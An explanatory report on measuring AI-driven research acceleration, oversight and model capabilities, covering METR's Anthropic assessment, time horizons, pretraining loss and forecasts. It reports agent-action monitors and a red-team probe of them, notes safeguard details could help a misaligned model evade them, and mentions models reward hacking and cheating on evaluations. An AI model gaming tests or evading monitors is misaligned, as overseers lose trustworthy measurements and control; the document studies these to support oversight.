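How a company labels its compute is harder to check than how much it uses in total. A researcher could file a capabilities experiment under safety, and some work belongs under both, since training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to verify the change in their example, where capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%,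 but not to check a safety share of 6%, for which the error would be far too large.

### How much research does AI perform?

Anthropic measures AI-led research on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where no person is involved. The levels in between cover assistance, collaboration, and AL4, where AI does most of the task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of it was fully autonomous.

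Anthropic reached these figures in several steps:

1. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate copy of Claude, acting as judge, assigned the automation level.

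Claude both gathers the evidence about its own work and grades it, which is an obvious weakness. Using a separate copy helps only if the two copies don't share blind spots. The sample also omits work that nobody wrote down, such as a conversation in which two researchers drop a bad idea, and people probably do most of that work. Because the measure depends on a threshold, a modest improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once, so a rise from 1% to 26% doesn't necessarily mean that AI's contribution grew 26-fold.

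Other companies use different measures. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). At Anthropic, Claude writes over 90% of the code, according to the news site The Decoder, which is more than three times the share of research that Claude leads.

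In a hypothetical example, a team makes 100 code changes in a week. AI writes 12 without direction and 70 under an engineer's direction, and engineers write the other 18 themselves. The AI's changes average 110 lines, and the engineers' average 50. An engineer approves every change before it takes effect.

| What the company counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes that AI made without direction | 12% |
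| Changes that AI wrote | 82% |
| Lines that AI wrote | 91% |
| Changes that a person steered or contributed to | 88% |
| Changes that a person approved | 100% |

A company could truthfully quote 91% to impress investors or 88% to reassure regulators. Anthropic's 26% covers many kinds of research tasks and is based on a different test of who was in charge, so Google DeepMind's 88% doesn't show that AI does less at Google than at Anthropic.

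Code is also only part of research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated what the increase would imply if the new code were as good and as concise, line for line, as the old. In every mathematical model Kwa tried, a researcher's total output more than doubled. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree and that nobody else checked the mathematics.

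The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about code quality. In a simple model where coding and other work count equally towards research output, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If half of that code is unnecessary, the multiplier falls to 2. The code history shows how many lines the staff merged, but not how many they needed.

Executives' remarks are even harder to interpret. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Weeks earlier, the lab had reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Conditions may have changed in between, or AI may have been doing a large share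 of the work that kept progress on its existing trend, but "major factor" is too vague for anyone to tell which.

### How much of the work do people review?

The software that stores a company's code records who approved each change and when. An inspector could use these records to count approvals and look for signs of carelessness, such as a 2,000-line change approved within 30 seconds. But an approval doesn't prove that anyone understood the change. The records may also list an engineer as the author of code that an AI agent wrote, unless the company's tools label AI-written code.

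Some reviewers are now AI models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Automated review is a useful addition because those bugs had escaped the earlier checks, but its use is a reason to report human and automated review separately.

Anthropic's figures on oversight cover its agents' actions as well as the code they write. One monitoring system checks an agent's actions before they take effect. In August 2026, it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, IT之家 reports, which comes to at least 21,000. Another system reviews finished sessions. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

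Logs can confirm all of these counts, but they don't show how well the oversight works. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses most of what they try. To tell which, someone has to plant bad behaviour and count how much of it gets through. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. The rate of missed attacks in a test like Rein's would be more informative than the number of blocked actions.

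### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure how much faster Anthropic is progressing, and how much of the speedup is due to AI. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Anthropic had invited the researchers in, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it free use of their models.

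Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff reviewing Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the material, which also includes the company's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and forecasts for a future model.

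METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of a capability index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

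That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of doing the analysis. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

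METR is even more tentative about the cause. Its staff guess that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for growth in research compute. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, which gives a company good reason to buy more chips for experiments.

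Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have multiplied progress by about 1.46, and the extra compute alone by about 1.37. Whether AI also caused the part of the speed-up that came from compute depends on why the company bought the compute. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part too, and METR and Tadepalli are partly answering different questions.

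### What a reader can infer from a redacted assessment

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

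Under these terms, a reader knows that researchers with no fee at stake saw extensive internal data, and knows roughly what is missing. METR also says it could state its overall conclusions about risk freely. But outsiders can't check how METR got from the hidden evidence to those conclusions, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. For example, Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't find out which bottlenecks METR considered.

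Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may well be right, but the redactions alone don't show it, since evidence can also be highly informative by raising doubts.

An earlier document shows how much a redaction can change a reader's impression. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it left readers more confident than Anthropic was. In its *Review of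 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An assessment can be useful even when its evidence is secret. Investors can rely on an audit opinion without seeing the auditor's working papers because a second auditor, applying the same standards to the same papers, should reach much the same answer. METR, by contrast, had to devise its own method, and no regulator checks the result. METR also needed an invitation from Anthropic, which Anthropic could decline to repeat.

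Even so, an outsider with access can catch mistakes that readers cannot. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey on model use had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but based that view on other evidence.

### What companies could disclose about internal models

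Charnock and colleagues list questions that every developer could answer. They point out that rules in California and the European Union, which already require some reporting on internal use, don't specify what information to give.

Under one definition, a model is internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as conducting AI research, generating training data, or maintaining the systems on which the company builds its models. Most earlier definitions cover only models that nobody outside the developer can use, so a company could release a model and stop reporting on it, even if that model was still writing the training code for its successor.

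| Category | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests relevant to automating AI research; the share of internal use that goes to them |
| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misbehaviour |
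| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its rules |

Disclosure has drawbacks, and Charnock and colleagues propose remedies for most of them. Details of compute or of a new model family could tip off competitors about a training run, so auditors and regulators would get them immediately and the public after a short delay. A visible shift of compute to internal use could provoke other companies into speeding up, so Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only a summary or an index, or reporting the figures confidentially. Frequent testing is expensive, so a company would report scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

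Information about usage could reveal how a company organises its research, and details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade them. The paper proposes publishing a general description of both and giving the specifics to trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. It acknowledges that a company's reputation could still suffer if those outsiders dislike what they find, but argues that companies benefit from finding problems early. That is true in the long term, but an executive a month away from a share sale may be more concerned about the immediate risk to the company's reputation.

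The list would also need tighter wording before anyone could compare the answers. It lets a company use operations, GPU-hours or tokens to measure the share of internal use that goes to internally deployed models. A large model uses far more computation per token than a small one, so a company could report a low share in tokens and a high share in GPU-hours for the same month.

### Which facts could an auditor check now?

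An auditor could already check chip deliveries, the energy use of a whole site, the list of people with access to an unreleased model, and the number of code changes that a person approved. Each is recorded in a log, bill or meter, so two competent inspectors should get the same result. The main obstacle is access. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and have them monitor measures such as those it published in September.

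The division of a company's compute between safety and other work is almost verifiable. The total can be checked against the number of chips, but the split can't be verified until companies share a rule for what counts as safety work and how to treat jobs with two purposes.

Verifying the share of research that AI leads will take more groundwork, because companies have yet to agree on what a task is, how much each task should count, and what "leading" means. Until they do, an auditor could still check that a company followed its own published method. To check Anthropic's figure of 26%, people could regrade 300 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's grades. This would give a figure accurate to about five percentage points and show whether Claude's grades overstate its role, but it would not make the figure comparable with Google DeepMind's.

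The share of the acceleration that AI caused is the hardest fact to audit, because estimating it means comparing Anthropic's progress with what the company would have achieved without AI, which no log records.

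## How well can a model's present capabilities be measured?

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. The main public evidence for this is a set of test scores, so the estimate can be no more reliable than the tests. Two competent testers can get different scores from the same model without either making a mistake.

### How testers produce a score

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy uses "evaluation" to mean the complete process of measuring a model's performance, of which the benchmark is only one part. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such process:

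1. METR chooses tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
2. It connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. Staff try out scaffolds on a small practice set and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability.
3. It runs the model six times on each task, with a limit on time and on tokens.
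4. It looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns the points without doing the task. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and settle the scores.
5. It fits a statistical curve that turns the results into a single number.

The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes one to two weeks or more because equipment fails and tasks turn out to need repairs.

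Scores often don't support the claims based on them. A score covers particular tasks under particular conditions, while the claim is usually about work in general. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own capability index.

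### Why a failed test may reflect weak testing

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have run out of tokens, a tool may have crashed, or the scoring program may have rejected a correct answer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the organization changed 53 of its tasks and removed 15 in January 2026, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or the tasks were easy to cheat on.

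Elicitation is testers' term for getting the best performance out of a model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which differ in how much effort has gone into the scaffold, tools and prompts.

METR could see how testing software affects results when it replaced its own program, Vivaria, with another, Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks with both. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded half the time on tasks 9.2 minutes long under Vivaria and 6.0 minutes long under Inspect. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of this variation is noise, but GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often under Vivaria, and METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold slightly improved their performance.

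How hard testers try to get a high score matters most for safety claims. Developers justify releasing a model partly by arguing that it cannot do certain dangerous things, and a low score supports that argument only if the testers made a serious effort. Suppose a model fails every task in a hacking test with a budget of $10 a task, while an attacker might spend $1,000. A developer that raised the budget tenfold, tried several scaffolds and saw no improvement would have a much stronger case than one that reported the first result.

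### What a time horizon means

METR introduced its best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR usually reports the 50% horizon. The curve behind it can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with h of two hours and b of 1. It has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one, so its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes.

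The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not the time a model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

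The human times come mostly from contractors with about five years' experience who had never seen the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes such a contractor two hours, and someone who knows the code might need much less.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes | 4.7 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 2.7 |
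| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 6.5 |

The first four rows come from METR's January 2026 revision, the Opus 4.6 figures from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last row from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

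The ranges leave out some of the uncertainty. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours when METR changed its tasks and software, though the model was the same. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who finished a task and ignores those who gave up, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of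 the analysis. An error that affects all models' horizons equally does not change their growth rate.

Even the growth rate is hard to interpret, because longer tasks are not always harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

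### METR's November 2026 update

By spring 2026 METR had few tasks hard enough to test the best models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. Without them, the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

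On 20 November, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR kept the basic method but added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

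"About a week" is a rough central estimate. If its error range were proportionally as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, the true horizon could be anywhere from about two working days to more than five weeks. The longer tasks should have narrowed the range, but the times humans need to complete them are estimates.

The estimated doubling time also depends partly on the tasks used to measure it. In January, METR shortened its estimate for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, largely because it had changed the tasks. The new figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and some of this difference may again come from the tasks.

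The full title of the update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's experience over the year suggests several reasons:

- **Long tasks are expensive to time.** In January METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Having three experts each do twenty 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person.
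- **Models cheat.** METR could not produce a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem that Metavert puts down to cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate what the model could have done honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did.
- **Some work has no answer key.** METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models scored arguments less well than people did.

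The results on judgement help check the week-long horizon, because research depends on choosing good questions as well as writing code. But they are softer evidence, because METR's own staff judged what was "useful", and other researchers might have set a different standard. A count of zero also doesn't show how close the best attempts came.

### Pretraining loss

Two days after METR's update, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that requires no tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge body of text. He wants developers to compare how well their models predict text, and to base shared safety standards partly on the results.

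The measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. At each point in a text, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm and reverses its sign. The average over the whole text is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

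L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative natural logs of those probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token thus rose from 37% to 40% and then to over 45%. Although these gains look small, OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

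Loss avoids several problems with task-based tests. The tester needs no scaffold, time limit or human baseline, and a model can't improve its score by hacking the grader. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

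Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its perplexity measurement, because the test text comes from the company's own code. Keeping the text private also makes it less likely to appear in the training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but does not rule it out.

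The choice of tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, can also change the result. Suppose the terms for a passage add up to 900 under two different tokenizers. The loss is 0.90 if the tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 if it cuts it into 900 longer ones, although the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that its graph may not correct for this. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

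### Capability indexes

Capability indexes combine many benchmarks into one score. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic uses the same method with its own mix of internal and public benchmarks.

The method, called item response theory, also lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. In its simplest form, the model's expected score depends on the gap between them:

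expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose model A was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and model B on the same medium one and a hard one. The medium benchmark links the two models, so a computer can search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all four results. An index can therefore track progress for years, even though each benchmark is useful for only part of that time.

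A capability index depends on which tests it averages. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress appears mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models intensively. An index made up largely of programming and mathematics tests will rise faster than one that gives more weight to tests of judgement.

Index scores also have error ranges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so a lead of two or three points may not reflect a real difference. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals as a thermometer does, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. An index is therefore better evidence of which model is stronger than of how much stronger it is.

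### Kaplan's comparison of loss and index scores

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki by publishing his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, lists the figures he used, with scores on Anthropic's version of the index:

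| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so a Claude model's loss can't be compared with a GPT model's. Kaplan's comparisons avoid this problem because each is between models from the same company.

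The three Sonnets predict text about equally well, but the last scores ten points higher than the first. The three-point difference between Sonnet 3.5 and 3.6 could be noise if Anthropic's index is about as uncertain as Epoch's, but the ten-point difference is less likely to be. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss by a clear margin but scores 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points.

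Most importantly, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers used it to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Loss describes the model before this stage, and overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as saying that written-out reasoning does not reduce perplexity anyway. Loss also leaves out tools and scaffolds.

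Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-5, released between them, had a time horizon about sixty times GPT-4's. Anyone relying on loss alone would have missed most of the progress in those years.

Kaplan's table also contains evidence for Pachocki's view. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length before answering, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores ten points higher. So loss seems to track ability when later training is similar. Loss measures the base model, and a sudden improvement in it deserves attention even before the developer trains the model further.

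The disagreement is sharper over limits. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels of loss that they will not pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to oaoage, Kaplan replies that a company could shift its measured loss by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes a more basic objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Nobody knows what a model with a loss of 0.70 can do, even though a limit set there would be precise. Kaplan favours using several measures together, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and the effect of AI on AI research. That would be harder to game, though each added measure would involve its own choices of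 method.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

A capability claim needs no error range when it rests on a computer-checked proof. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

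A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. An outsider can download the proof, confirm that the formal statement at the top is Fermat's theorem and that the proof adds no extra assumptions, and run the checker. The outsider doesn't need access to Anthropic's model or scaffold, and doesn't have to trust Anthropic. The checker rejects a wrong argument even if it is persuasive enough that it might fool a human grader.

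The proof therefore shows that this system could produce a very long, correct formal argument. The system includes the agents, the checker and the researcher, so the result doesn't measure what one model can do alone. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the result is also evidence about translating and completing known mathematics more than about discovering new mathematics. The proof doesn't show who wrote it, so only Anthropic's logs can confirm the company's account of the 11 days and the single researcher.

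A proof is very little evidence of reliability, because a system that succeeds once in a hundred tries produces the same file as one that succeeds every time. Even if Anthropic had tried only once, a single success would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate as low as 5%. Showing at that confidence level that a system succeeds at least 95% of the time would take 59 successes in a row on comparable tasks. Companies also tend to announce the problems their models solved and not mention the others.

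The agents could also use the checker at any moment to find out whether a step was valid, an unusual advantage that lawyers and managers don't have. The proof is excellent evidence of what AI can do when a computer can check its work, but METR's results on judgement suggest that performance drops without that help.

### What a reported score needs

Most capabilities have no equivalent of a proof checker, so the developer has to supply the details others need to repeat the test or interpret the result.

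| What to report | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | A public model may differ from the one the company tested |
| Tasks and their version | METR's change of tasks and software raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% |
| Scaffold, tools, and token and time limits | A weak setup can hide an ability |
| Runs per task, and whether the score counts the best run or the average | A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 88% chance of at least one success in six |
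| Scoring method and treatment of cheating | One rule may count a run as a success that another counts as a failure |
| Whether the model may have seen the answers in training | A high score may reflect memory |
| Source of any human comparison | A time from an expert who did the task is better evidence than a guess |
| Error range and what it covers | Small leads may be noise |
| Other setups the testers tried | A low score means more after a serious attempt to raise it |

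The developer can easily publish most of this, but the tasks themselves are harder to publish because they can then leak into the next model's training data. The developer can instead publish a few examples and let an outside tester run the full set in private.

Outsiders can't repeat even a fully documented score once the developer stops letting them run the model. METR recalculated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

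## How uncertain are forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasts of AI capability usually start from test scores, so they contain every error in the scores as well as the forecaster's guesses about the future. Forecasters use four main methods: extending past trends, modeling how computing power and research produce progress, running tournaments that later score people's probability estimates, and surveying experts. All four now have a track record on AI, with large overestimates and underestimates of progress.

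### Extending a trend

The simplest method assumes that a quantity will keep doubling at the same rate. If it now stands at H and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H × 2^(t/d)

One measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In 2025 METR estimated that this horizon doubled about every seven months. Its latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months.

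| Doubling time | Growth after 12 months | Growth after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 102-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |

If the best model today can do tasks that take a person a week, and that length doubles every four months, the best model in two years will be able to do tasks that take a person 64 weeks, which is longer than a working year. If the length doubles every seven months, it will be able to do tasks that take about 11 weeks.

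The starting point is uncertain too. The top of METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 times the bottom. A 12-fold increase takes about 14 months at one doubling every four months, so two forecasters who started from opposite ends of that range would date the same milestone about 14 months apart, even if they agreed about everything else.

The formula doesn't explain why the trend should continue. Growth could slow if developers can't keep adding chips at the present rate, or speed up if AI does more of the research. The measure may also be a poor guide to real work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on some software engineering (SWE) tasks that take people years or even decades. This applied only to tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. At 90% reliability,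 the predicted task length was closer to hours or days for the same kind of task.

These doubts compound. Suppose a forecaster thinks the trend has a 70% chance of lasting two more years, and that a model with a 64-week horizon has a 50% chance of being able to run a real project of that length. The chance of having a model that can run such a project on time is then 35%. Neither the 70% nor the 50% comes from the trend line.

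### Modelling compute and research

A model of what causes AI progress can account for changes that a trend line leaves out, such as a chip shortage. The best-known such model is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. It links AI's abilities to "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

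In August 2026 the group added a simpler calculation based on coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI's help. Kokotajlo's central estimates were as follows:

1. Uplift is now 2, meaning that engineers work twice as fast as they would without AI.
2. The gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months.
3. An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone around May 2028.

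The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of the results from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. With that value, the same calculation puts the milestone 44 months away, in spring 2030. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 4, which puts the milestone 13 months away, in September 2027. Kokotajlo thinks the staff probably overestimate their own speed-up.

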